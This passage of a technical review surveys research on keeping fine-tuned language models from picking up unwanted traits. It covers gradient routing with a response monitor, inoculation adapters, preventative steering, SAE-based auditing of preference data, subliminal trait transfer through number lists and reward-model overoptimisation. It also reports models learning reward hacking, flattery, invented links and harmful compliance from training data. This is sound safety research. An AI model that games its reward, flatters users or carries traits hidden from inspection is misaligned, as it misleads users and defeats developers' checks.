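Cloud and colleagues call their explanation absorption, and it resembles the one for preventative steering. The extra neurons learn about forests from labelled stories. They also help predict unlabelled stories, which reduces the error there and leaves the other neurons less to learn. The effect also appeared in a model with 700 million parameters. Although they routed only 20 words related to virology, after deletion, some repair training and retraining on two virology texts, the loss was 0.18 higher on virology and only 0.03 higher on ordinary text.

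Another gradient routing experiment used reinforcement learning to train an agent on a small grid, where it should walk to a diamond and avoid a ghost. The reward distinguished between the two only in some episodes, and the agent could observe which episodes these were. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided the ghost in supervised episodes and sought it out in the others. Gradient routing trained a separate subnetwork for each target. With 5 per cent of episodes supervised, the diamond subnetwork alone did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much supervision. Language models are much messier than this setting, and the method depends on the network still behaving coherently after one of its subnetworks is deleted.

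*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) adapts the idea to RL on a pretrained transformer. It adds two small trainable modules, one to keep and one to discard. A monitor checks each response, and flagged responses don't update the module that will be kept. Unflagged responses may still contain the bad behaviour, so the method needs absorption to cover what the monitor misses. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which would cancel the changes in scale that routing introduces, so the method computes that estimate from the unrouted gradient.

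### Inoculation adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. Their shared inner dimension is called the rank. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, use one such correction, or adapter, to supply the unwanted trait while another learns the task:

$$y = (W + B_{\text{trait}}A_{\text{trait}} + B_{\text{task}}A_{\text{task}})\,x$$

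One method first trains a trait adapter on data that shows only the unwanted trait. It then trains a task adapter on the mixed data, with both adapters active in the forward pass but only the task adapter updated. The trait adapter is discarded at inference.

One experiment used dangerous advice in French about extreme sports as task data, and the aim was for the model to learn the French without the misalignment. The trait adapter was trained on general chats with answers rewritten to be badly misaligned, so the developer doesn't need harmful examples from the same subject. Two variants add trainable gates. One lets the network weaken the trait adapter for particular tokens, and the other also gates the task adapter in the opposite direction.

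Across nine experiments, the plain version suppressed unwanted traits the most, but it lost more of the wanted traits than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. The first gated variant suppressed unwanted traits more than preventative steering did and kept about as much of the wanted ones. The confidence intervals are wide, so these rankings could change.

Adapters have a clearer advantage over inoculation prompting for traits that no prompt can draw out. Riché and colleagues trained a model on French text with every letter shifted by a cipher, hoping that it would learn French but not the cipher. All three kinds of adapter achieved this fairly well, even though the task data contained no unencoded French words. Inoculation prompting failed because the original model couldn't write the cipher on request. With plain adapters, prompts resembling the inoculation prompt also brought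 the trait back less often and less strongly. The second gated variant was worse in this respect.

### What the defences cost

Kaczér and colleagues compared preventative steering with defences that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. One adds a KL penalty, computed on the training data, to the SFT loss. Another adds a feature-distance penalty, $\lambda \lVert x_\theta - x_{\theta_0} \rVert^2$, where $x_\theta$ and $x_{\theta_0}$ are the activations of the trained and original models at every fifth layer. A third mixes in 5 per cent of safe instruction data, selecting answers that are much less probable under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned model. Kaczér and colleagues removed refusals from this data because including them made the trained model less coherent.

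| Defence | Misaligned on general questions | Bad advice on medical questions | Redefined arithmetic | Maths after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% | 37.7% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% | 0% | 87.7% |
| Feature distance | 20.2% | 51.3% | 37.7% | – |
| Preventative steering | 0.2% | 29.7% | 39.2% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 9.8% | 52.5% | 38.4% | 91.0% |
| Selected safe data | 1.5% | 52.4% | 38.5% | – |

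The first two columns come from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bad medical advice. Kaczér and colleagues treat a loss of bad advice as a sign that a defence interferes with learning, although the loss is harmless in itself. The arithmetic task is a cleaner test. It swaps the meanings of the four operators, so the correct answers contradict the arithmetic the original model learned, and the KL penalty prevented the model from learning any of them. But on questions in Faroese, where the untrained model scored zero, the KL penalty did no harm (44.6 per cent, against 41.6 with plain SFT). The penalty may therefore impair learning only on tasks that contradict what the model already does.

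Preventative steering prevented misalignment best on this dataset but failed under RL. The model's score on the maths problems fell from 66.3 to 38.3 per cent. With a fifth of the steering strength, it ended at 66.0 per cent, so the model had learned nothing. In SFT the responses are fixed, but in RL the model writes them with the evil vector active, which probably degrades the attempts it learns from. The RL test used a 3-billion-parameter model and harmless data, so it measures only the damage steering does, not whether it prevents misalignment. An inoculation prompt did no damage in the same test. Riché and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that such prompts cut the misalignment caused by reward hacking in production RL by 75 to 90 per cent.

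The KL penalty looks good in the table, but it was the worst method overall in Riché and colleagues' nine experiments. The two studies define success differently. Kaczér and colleagues count any reduction in how far bad behaviour spreads as a success, while Riché and colleagues also require a wanted trait, such as answering in French, to spread to new questions. A penalty that limits all generalisation therefore does well on the first measure and badly on the second. Riché and colleagues also applied the penalty to neutral examples, whereas Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the training data.

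### Side effects on refusals

Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering partly because it preserves scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether it also preserves refusals. They fine-tuned three chat models on data that showed either hallucination or sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement), while adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. The table shows how often harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark succeeded at strengths 0 and 3.

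| Model | Hallucination data | Sycophancy data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 48% → 48% |

MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the strength changed, so they did not reflect these shifts. The hallucination vector affected refusals more than it affected hallucination, which stayed at 70 per cent or above in every model. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data reduced refusals, and the vector may mostly have counteracted that reduction.

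For sycophancy, results differed between the two benchmarks. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no net change on HarmBench, but its compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest rose from 42 to 59 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, and the steering layer for this model was a guess scaled up from the smaller model's. Still, developers who use preventative steering should test refusals on more than one benchmark.

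### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

The number of trainable weights can affect whether training shifts the model's activations along the persona direction. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA at several ranks and with full fine-tuning. They measured the cosine similarity between the change in the model's activations and the persona direction, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite.

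| Training | Misaligned answers | Similarity to persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

They suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn insecure code as a separate skill, so strengthening an existing persona is an easier way to lower the loss. As evidence, moving the activations towards the persona lowered the loss on insecure code more than on secure code before training, but made almost no difference after full fine-tuning.

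This doesn't make full fine-tuning safe. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, about 22 per cent of the same model's answers were misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt also point out that full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign GPT-4o. The pattern across ranks was also absent in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models.

Across four datasets, the more strongly the persona direction affected the loss after training, the higher the misalignment rate. The slope measuring this effect was 0.004 for insecure code (0.1% misalignment), 0.106 for sports advice (6.4%), 0.130 for financial advice (13.9%) and 0.150 for medical advice (21.7%). Developers can't yet use this measurement to predict misalignment in advance because it requires a finished training run.

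It is also unclear how well one vector covers different kinds of bad data. Nadaf's three misaligned models had changed in nearly the same way. But after correcting for directions along which activations generally vary a lot, Drake and Eberstadt found a similarity of only 0.27 between the directions for code and medical advice, and 0.03 to 0.12 for the other pairs. In practice, though, Kaczér and colleagues' single evil vector cut misalignment by more than 90 per cent on all four datasets.

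### Choosing between the methods

Preventative steering is a reasonable first choice for SFT when the developer knows which trait to prevent and a prompt can elicit it. Computing the steering vector took Kaczér and colleagues less than one GPU-hour. If no prompt works but the developer can collect or write examples of the trait, an inoculation adapter is more suitable. It fits most naturally into LoRA training, and Riché and colleagues tested it only there. Steering and projection work with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, but a developer should avoid subtracting a persona vector during training.

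Developers can't build a persona vector or a trait adapter for a trait they haven't identified. Applying an SAE or PCA to a trial run may still reveal a direction worth deleting. This is the main reason to use CAFT, as long as the developer checks that the model still learns the task. Mixing in selected safe data also doesn't require identifying the trait. Gradient routing is most useful when a developer can recognise some instances of a behaviour but knows they will miss many others.

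Customers who fine-tune a model through a company's interface usually can't access activations or gradients, so they can change only the prompts and the data. The company can use any of these methods. For RL, I would start with inoculation prompts or clean data, because the only direct test of persona vectors in RL went badly and gradient routing requires maintaining a monitor and a second module.

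## Finding out what preference data will teach before training on it

Most of the methods described so far require a developer to know which trait to prevent. But preference data can teach traits that nobody thought to look for, and hundreds of thousands of pairs are too many to read. Bhalla and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire built a pipeline that lists likely traits before training starts. They applied it to Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs from the research institute Ai2, then trained on the dataset to check the predictions.

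### Scoring what the labels reward

The pipeline starts from the model after SFT, in this case Llama 3.1 8B. Bhalla and colleagues trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on its activations and ran every chosen and rejected response through it. For each response, they recorded the share of tokens on which each feature was active. A single feature is often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so they grouped features that tend to be active in the same texts, which gave 814 clusters. One covers discussions of Judaism and Christianity.

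They also sorted the preference pairs into 512 groups by topic, adding up the activity in both responses and ignoring which one the judge had preferred. Two pairs about violent stories can then end up in the same group even if the refusal was chosen in one and rejected in the other. Grouping pairs by the difference between their responses would have made the next step circular, because any consistent difference within a group would come from the grouping itself.

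The next step scores each combination of a feature cluster and a group of pairs. For a given pair $i$, a feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1 per cent of the chosen response's tokens but not of the rejected one's, −1 in the opposite case and 0 otherwise. Let $u_i$ be the average over the features in the cluster. The score for a group $B$ is

$$\Delta = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \in B} u_i \; - \; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \notin B} u_i.$$

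Suppose a cluster of ten features represents refusal. In one pair, the rejected response activates seven of them and the chosen response activates only one of those seven. The six features active only in the rejected response count as −1 and the other four as 0, so $u_i = -0.6$. If $u_i$ averages −0.30 among requests for dangerous stories and +0.05 everywhere else, $\Delta$ is −0.35, so on this topic the chosen responses tend to show fewer signs of refusal than the rejected ones. Subtracting the average elsewhere matters because chosen responses may be longer throughout the dataset, which would make many features more likely to pass the threshold.

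The pipeline also divides $\Delta$ by the standard deviation of $u_i$ to get an effect size. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the effect size in the example is −0.7. The guide to Goodfire's interactive viewer treats values around 0.5 as medium and around 0.8 as large.

To remove flukes, Bhalla and colleagues recomputed $\Delta$ separately on the odd and even rows of the dataset and kept a result only if both halves had the same sign. A result with values of −0.31 and −0.39 passes, and the smaller magnitude, 0.31, determines its rank. A result with values of −0.75 and +0.05 has the same average but fails. The sign check alone is a weak filter because a result that is pure noise has about an even chance of passing, and there are more than 400,000 combinations of group and cluster. Near-duplicate pairs can also end up in both halves. Ranking by the smaller magnitude probably removes more noise,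 since a large effect rarely appears twice by chance.

A second version of the pipeline clusters the features that are active on prompts, selects the pairs whose prompts activate a cluster most strongly, and checks whether the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs differ in a way that they don't in other pairs. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that also rewards refusing harmless requests for advice.

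### How well the scores predicted training

Bhalla and colleagues had the model answer prompts from Dolci before and after training it on that dataset with DPO. They compared the change in each feature cluster with the predicted change. The first version of the pipeline predicted the changes with $R^2 = 0.9$, and the prompt-based version with $R^2 = 0.58$. The prompt-based version's lower figure is unsurprising, because many prompt clusters make up only about 0.1 per cent of the data and may hardly affect the model.

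Both figures come from Dolci's own prompts, so they don't show how far a behaviour will spread to other kinds of prompts. Some correlation was likely because DPO is designed to widen the gap between chosen and rejected responses, but it wasn't guaranteed, since the squeezing effect can move probability to responses that resemble neither. In a summary of the work, Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* claims to predict what "RL will amplify or suppress", but these experiments used DPO. In RL, the model would learn from its own responses, which the dataset doesn't contain.

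One prediction did hold on separate safety benchmarks. The pipeline found groups of pairs in which the preferred response complied with an unsafe request and the rejected one discouraged it, which suggested that DPO would make harmful responses more common. After DPO, their average rate rose from 15.7 to 21.7 per cent.

The prompt-based version found stranger patterns. The chosen responses to speculative physics questions praised the user's thinking. On sensitive topics, Dolci taught the model to add links, most of which were invented. Other pairs taught it details of benchmarks, which makes later scores on them harder to trust. Ai2's account of the work, dated 9 September 2026, describes a cluster of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. DPO made the model more willing to write such stories, a change few developers would have thought to test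 for.

### Four ways to remove an unwanted lesson

Once a developer has found an unwanted concept, the simplest remedy is to filter the data. Example filtering removes whole pairs, while token filtering removes only the tokens flagged by a probe or SAE feature. The developer can also keep the data and use inoculation prompts or steering to supply the concept during training, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn it.

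The fourth remedy, reward shaping, subtracts a concept score $c(x,y)$ from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y).$$

The score can be the activation of an SAE feature, the output of a probe, or the dot product of the activations with a steering vector. DPO has no separate reward to correct, so Bhalla and colleagues put the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, $c_w$ and $c_l$, into the loss:

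$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l) + \lambda (c_w - c_l)\big),$$

where $s_\theta$ is again the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. They computed the concept scores once, before DPO, so training couldn't change them.

Suppose the unwanted concept is bold type and the chosen response has more of it, with $c_w - c_l = 1$. At the start of DPO the implied rewards are equal, so the loss normally gives the pair a weight of $1 - \sigma(0) = 0.5$. With $\lambda = 2$, the weight falls to $1 - \sigma(2) \approx 0.12$, as if the pair were already well separated. Pairs with equal amounts of bold type keep a weight of 0.5.

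A negative $\lambda$ strengthens a concept. For example, if $c$ measures refusal and $\lambda = -2$, a pair that prefers compliance to refusal, with a difference of −1, has a weight of 0.12, while a pair that prefers refusal, with a difference of +1, has a weight of 0.88. This weakens the harmful pair's effect on training and strengthens the safe pair's, whereas filtering can only remove the harmful pair.

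Bhalla and colleagues first tested all four remedies on traits they had planted in about 5 per cent of the SFT and DPO data. One trait was using the word "goblin", which then appeared in half of the model's responses on a set of benchmarks. Every remedy reduced the planted traits. Token filtering was less reliable for traits such as formality, which affect a whole response rather than a few words.

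### Formatting

Training on Dolci also leads models to add decorative formatting to their answers. Bhalla and colleagues targeted bold type, emoji, horizontal rules, tables and dashes, one at a time, and counted how often each appeared after training. These can be counted exactly, so the comparison doesn't depend on a judge model. Token filtering and reward shaping were best at returning the rates to their pre-DPO levels, with little loss of accuracy on other tasks. Results varied a lot with the tool that supplied the concept score.

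All the methods also affected formatting they hadn't targeted. For instance, a linear probe trained to detect tables partly detected decorated text in general, so using it also reduced bold type, even though the examples it was trained to reject included another format. SAE features were more specific but reduced the targeted format less. A model may have one feature for bold type in Markdown and another for bold type in LaTeX, and a correction based on only one doesn't affect the other.

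This side effect is mostly harmless for formatting, since a developer who dislikes emoji may also be happy to lose some bold type. A flattery score that also responded to politeness would be more worrying.

### Safeguards

The safety experiments covered four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Three were trained on Dolci, and the largest, Tülu 3 70B, was trained on a different preference dataset. To filter the data, Bhalla and colleagues ranked the pairs by how much more the rejected response looked like a refusal than the chosen one, and removed the top 5 per cent. To shape the reward, they used the same refusal scores with a negative $\lambda$. Each cell in the table gives the rate of harmful responses, followed by the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

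| Model | Before DPO | DPO | DPO with filtering | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 89% | 21.7% / 99% | 15.6% / 96% | 4.0% / 84% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% / 90% | 13.2% / 98% | 5.8% / 93% | 1.4% / 80% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 90% | 14.3% / 100% | 5.1% / 98% | 3.4% / 96% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% / 88% | 19.7% / 98% | 5.0% / 94% | 0.3% / 86% |

DPO made every model more harmful but also more willing to answer harmless requests. Both remedies kept average accuracy on general benchmarks within about one point of plain DPO's.

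Bhalla and colleagues prefer reward shaping, which produced the fewest harmful responses in every model. But it also made three of the four models refuse more harmless requests than they did before DPO. With filtering, all four models did at least as well on both measures as they had before DPO, so filtering looks like the better default. Reward shaping is more useful when a developer wants a more cautious model than the data would produce, because changing $\lambda$ adjusts the balance between harmful responses and refusals. For the smaller models, the table shows the best of several settings, so a developer who can't use benchmark results to choose settings should expect somewhat worse results.

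Steering was less effective. When Bhalla and colleagues steered on the chosen responses to strengthen refusal, the 70-billion-parameter model still gave harmful responses 17.9 per cent of the time. Its refusal vector also had less effect on its behaviour after training, which suggests that training had compensated for the intervention. Steering on the rejected responses, to account for what the data taught rather than oppose it, reduced the rate to 8.8 per cent.

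Inoculation prompting didn't consistently improve results in these experiments, and the researchers dropped it from the comparison. It had worked on the planted traits, so its failure here can't be due to DPO alone. Planted traits are easier to describe in a prompt than whatever makes thousands of real responses too compliant.

### Why narrow behaviours were harder to remove

The remedies did much worse on four behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt. The table shows the best result for each, and lower is better.

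| Behaviour | Before DPO | DPO | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the benchmark from a description | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Content of the odd fan fiction (average rating) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Invented links on sensitive topics (number) | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for the user in physics answers (1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and removing nearly 10,000 pairs whose chosen response contained links reversed only about 15 per cent of the increase. The drop in physics praise was proportionally larger, but each test had only 100 prompts and the ratings were too noisy to show that the drop was real.

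One reason is that the concepts are correlated. Subtracting one concept's score leaves the others unchanged only if the concepts are independent. In one of Dolci's physics pairs, the chosen response tells a frustrated user that their concern is "profoundly valid", in bold type. Most of the clear flattery in Dolci seems to be in this physics cluster, so a model trained on the data has few chances to learn flattery separately from how it answers physics questions. Even with a lower score for flattery, training still rewards everything that accompanies it.

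Filtering has the same problem. Removing the fan-fiction cluster, about 0.3 per cent of the DPO pairs, left the rating slightly higher than with plain DPO. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger cluster of similar stories in Olmo's SFT data. They suggest that the model had already learned the behaviour, and that DPO pairs about related kinds of fiction then strengthened it. A developer therefore has to search the data from earlier stages too.

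The other reason is that the signal can be too sparse. The correction for each pair is $\lambda(c_w - c_l)$, so if the two responses flatter the user equally, the correction is zero for any $\lambda$. On a general set of flattery tests, the model already scored high before DPO, and DPO barely changed its score. Increasing $\lambda$ brought flattery back to roughly the pre-DPO level but no lower, and very large values reduced accuracy on other tasks. By contrast, when Bhalla and colleagues used reward shaping to make a model more playful, the trait increased steadily with the strength of the correction, while accuracy fell roughly linearly.

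For future work, they propose taking the structure of concepts into account, so that a developer could penalise agreement with false claims while keeping politeness, or penalise tables while keeping other formatting. For now, a developer who finds a narrow unwanted behaviour may do better to write new preference pairs that separate it from the behaviours that usually accompany it, such as physics answers that are equally good but differ in flattery, though the experiments didn't test this.

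### Tracing a behaviour to particular examples

Because Dolci and Olmo's training recipe are public, Goodfire's researchers could read the pairs behind a prediction, change the data and train again. Their safety result links unwanted behaviour more strongly to groups of training examples than to single ones. The filtering experiments removed up to 5 per cent of the pairs at once, so they show that the group mattered but not what any single pair contributed. One pair in 260,000 would be unlikely to make a measurable difference. Ai2 presents the result as a case of tracing unwanted behaviour to individual examples, but also says, more carefully, that the researchers found examples "associated with" the increased compliance and that these explained part of it.

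Influence functions estimate the effect of a single example without retraining. The developer first collects validation examples of the behaviour of interest. Let $g_{\text{val}}$ be the average gradient of the loss on them, and $g_d$ the gradient on a training example $d$. The full formula also involves the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which is too large to compute for a language model. A common simplification leaves it out:

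$$\text{influence}(d) \approx g_{\text{val}} \cdot g_d.$$

If $g_{\text{val}} = (2,1)$, a training example with gradient $(1,0)$ has an influence of 2, so a small step on it also lowers the validation loss. An example with gradient $(-1,1)$ has an influence of −1, so a small step on it raises the validation loss. As with Ren and Sutherland's decomposition, this holds only for a small step, because the gradients change during training.

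*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) works out the formula for DPO. The gradient for a pair depends on the difference between the gradients of its chosen and rejected responses, so the pair has influence only through how the two responses differ. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies the same dot product to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RL algorithm. PPO trains on the model's own attempts, which don't exist in advance, so the method scores each attempt after the model produces it. Software for this kind of analysis is also appearing, including *dattri-LLM* (2026), a library for large language models.

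Calculating a gradient for every training pair takes a lot of compute. Xiao and Aranguri's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) uses activations instead. It represents the change in behaviour and each training example as vectors built from the model's activations, then looks for the examples whose vectors are closest in direction to the behaviour-change vector. According to Goodfire, Xiao and Aranguri confirmed the attributions by editing the dataset and retraining.

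They also adapted LESS, an existing gradient method, to DPO for the same problem, in which distracting text in a prompt made a model comply with harmful requests. To reduce the computation, they trained a LoRA adapter on a random 5 per cent of the pairs and compressed its gradients to 8,192 numbers. They then wrote 150 validation pairs that marked the harmful response as preferred, and treated training pairs with similar gradients as possible causes of the problem.

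Influence functions need examples of the behaviour, so the developer must already know what to look for. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* also offers a way to find behaviours nobody has named, by clustering the similarities between behaviour changes and training examples, but only after training has changed those behaviours. The SAE pipeline can suggest such behaviours before training, but it describes groups of pairs rather than individual ones. It therefore makes sense to run the pipeline first and then use an attribution method to find the pairs responsible. The results of both are only hypotheses until someone removes the data and retrains the model.

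### What inspecting the data can miss

A dataset can also pass on a trait that appears nowhere in its text. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, lists of numbers passed on a love of owls. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. The model that writes the data is the "teacher" and the one trained on it is the "student". In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with several animals, again using a system prompt to give the teacher its preference. They discarded any answer containing anything besides three-digit numbers and separators, then trained the student on 10,000 of the remaining lists without the system prompt.

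A person reading this data would see only numbers, and a content filter would have nothing to flag. The SAE pipeline examines activations, so it might detect a trace of the trait, but Bhalla and colleagues didn't test it on such data.

The shared-initialisation theorem of Cloud, Le and colleagues gives one reason why unrelated data could carry a trait. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, on whatever prompts the student will train on. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\Delta_S \approx \eta J^\top J \Delta_T$, and

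$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

To first order, the student's weights therefore never move away from the teacher's, whatever the prompts are about. If training made the teacher like owls, imitating its number lists will tend to move the student in the same direction. The theorem doesn't say how large the effect is, and it requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights, because the same change to different weights need not have the same effect. It also doesn't strictly cover experiments, such as those of Nief and colleagues, where the teacher's trait comes from a prompt, since prompting doesn't change the teacher's weights.

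Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. They trained and tested the student, a Qwen model, with its default system prompt and varied the rank of the LoRA adapter. Before training, 8.9 per cent of the student's answers named a wolf. After training, the share was 1.0 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. The best rank depended on the animal, and a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank.

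The system prompt mattered just as much. Without it at test time, the rank 32 student named a wolf only 12.9 per cent of the time. Switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles, and switching it off only there removed nearly all of it. The student had apparently learned to treat the word as a cue. A developer who tests a student with a different prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss an inherited trait.

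Calling the effect a LoRA artifact may go too far. LoRA is a common way to fine-tune models, and the effect also appears reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface, whose training method isn't public. The full fine-tuning result comes from small open models that learned harmless preferences. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows the effect to be very small.

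Developers who train on another model's output should test that model for unwanted traits, even if it will write only mathematics or code, because checking the output isn't enough. If they have doubts about a teacher, they can choose one with a different pretrained base from the student's, in which case the theorem gives no reason to expect traits to transfer. However, an unrelated model's responses are likely to be further from what the student would write itself, and Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that training on such responses damages more of the student's existing skills. A good compromise is to use the student's own starting model as the teacher, with no unusual system prompt. It has no new trait to pass on, and developers can still select its best answers.

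## Keeping a reward signal accurate during reinforcement learning

Inspecting a preference dataset can reveal what its labels reward. But during RL, the model's responses drift away from those in the dataset, and the reward model has to score text that nobody has tested it on. Its scores can then keep rising while the responses get worse.

### Why the score and the quality separate

Selection alone causes some of the gap between the learned score and the true reward. Suppose the learned score equals the true reward plus independent random error, both normally distributed. The responses with the highest scores tend to have both high true rewards and positive errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate how much of a high score reflects true reward. If the true reward has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.25, the share is $1/(1+0.25)$,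 or 80 per cent. A response that scores 2 above average therefore has a true reward 1.6 above average, on average.

This kind of error makes progress look faster than it is, but choosing higher-scoring answers still improves quality. Quality can fall only if the errors are worse among the responses that training makes more likely. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length is padding.

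### The law for best-of-n sampling

Using human judges to track output quality during optimisation against a reward model would take a very large number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of them, and measured the gold score while optimising against the proxies.

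In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This moves the distribution of responses away from the original model by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Let $d$ be the square root of that divergence. The gain in gold score then fits

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $a$ is the initial rate of improvement and $b$ measures how quickly the proxy's errors take over. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gain reaches its peak of 1 at $d = 2$ and is back to zero at $d = 4$. The peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses, while losing the whole gain would take about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then checked its predictions up to 60,000.

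For RL, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with $d(a - b\log d)$, which bends down more slowly than their curve for best-of-$n$ sampling. RL needed much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ both to improve the gold score and to damage it, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. Adding a KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence and had the same effect as stopping the run earlier, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

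### How much optimisation the data can support

Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the RL formula to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The formula fit the data with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length didn't remove the decline. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

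Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true rewards, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

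Both limits arise because the best of $N$ random draws improves slowly as $N$ grows. For a normal distribution, it is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. A divergence of $K$ allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ responses, but the $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses and can't support a choice among more. The divergence budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million justifies about twice the divergence but raises the maximum gain by only about 40 per cent.

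To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxy, the peak gold score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with $R^2 = 0.992$, compared with 0.803 for $\sqrt{M}$. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990), so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The proof assumes that the responses' rewards are independent, and it predicts that the score levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues saw it fall. The tests selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model, and no one has yet checked the rule with human preferences or a full RL run.

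### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of response pairs they rank correctly. But the speed of RL also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose the model being trained gives two responses to a prompt equally often. The push towards the better response is $p(1-p)(r_1 - r_2)$, where $p$ is that response's probability and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the better and worse responses. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1 the push is 0.2, and with scores of 0.51 and 0.49 it is 0.005. Both reward models rank the pair correctly, but the model being trained learns 40 times faster with the first.

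Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) generalise this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores across the responses that the current model is likely to write. When this variance is low, small changes to the weights barely affect the expected reward. They prove that the time RL needs to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $(\text{variance})^{-1/3}$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is.

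They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B with several rewards, scaled to make their variances comparable. A strong public reward model was the gold standard. They trained some proxy reward models on pairs of responses written by Pythia and others on pairs from an existing dataset. Another reward kept the gold model's ranking but reduced the differences between its scores.

| Reward used for RL | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on dataset responses |
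|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on Pythia's pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained on dataset pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model, scores squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy raised the gold score more than training on the gold score directly. With longer training, gains from the proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse. After one pass, the increase in gold score correlated at 0.83 with variance and at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a handful of rewards, including one designed to be slow, so they are better evidence that variance matters than of how much weight to give it.

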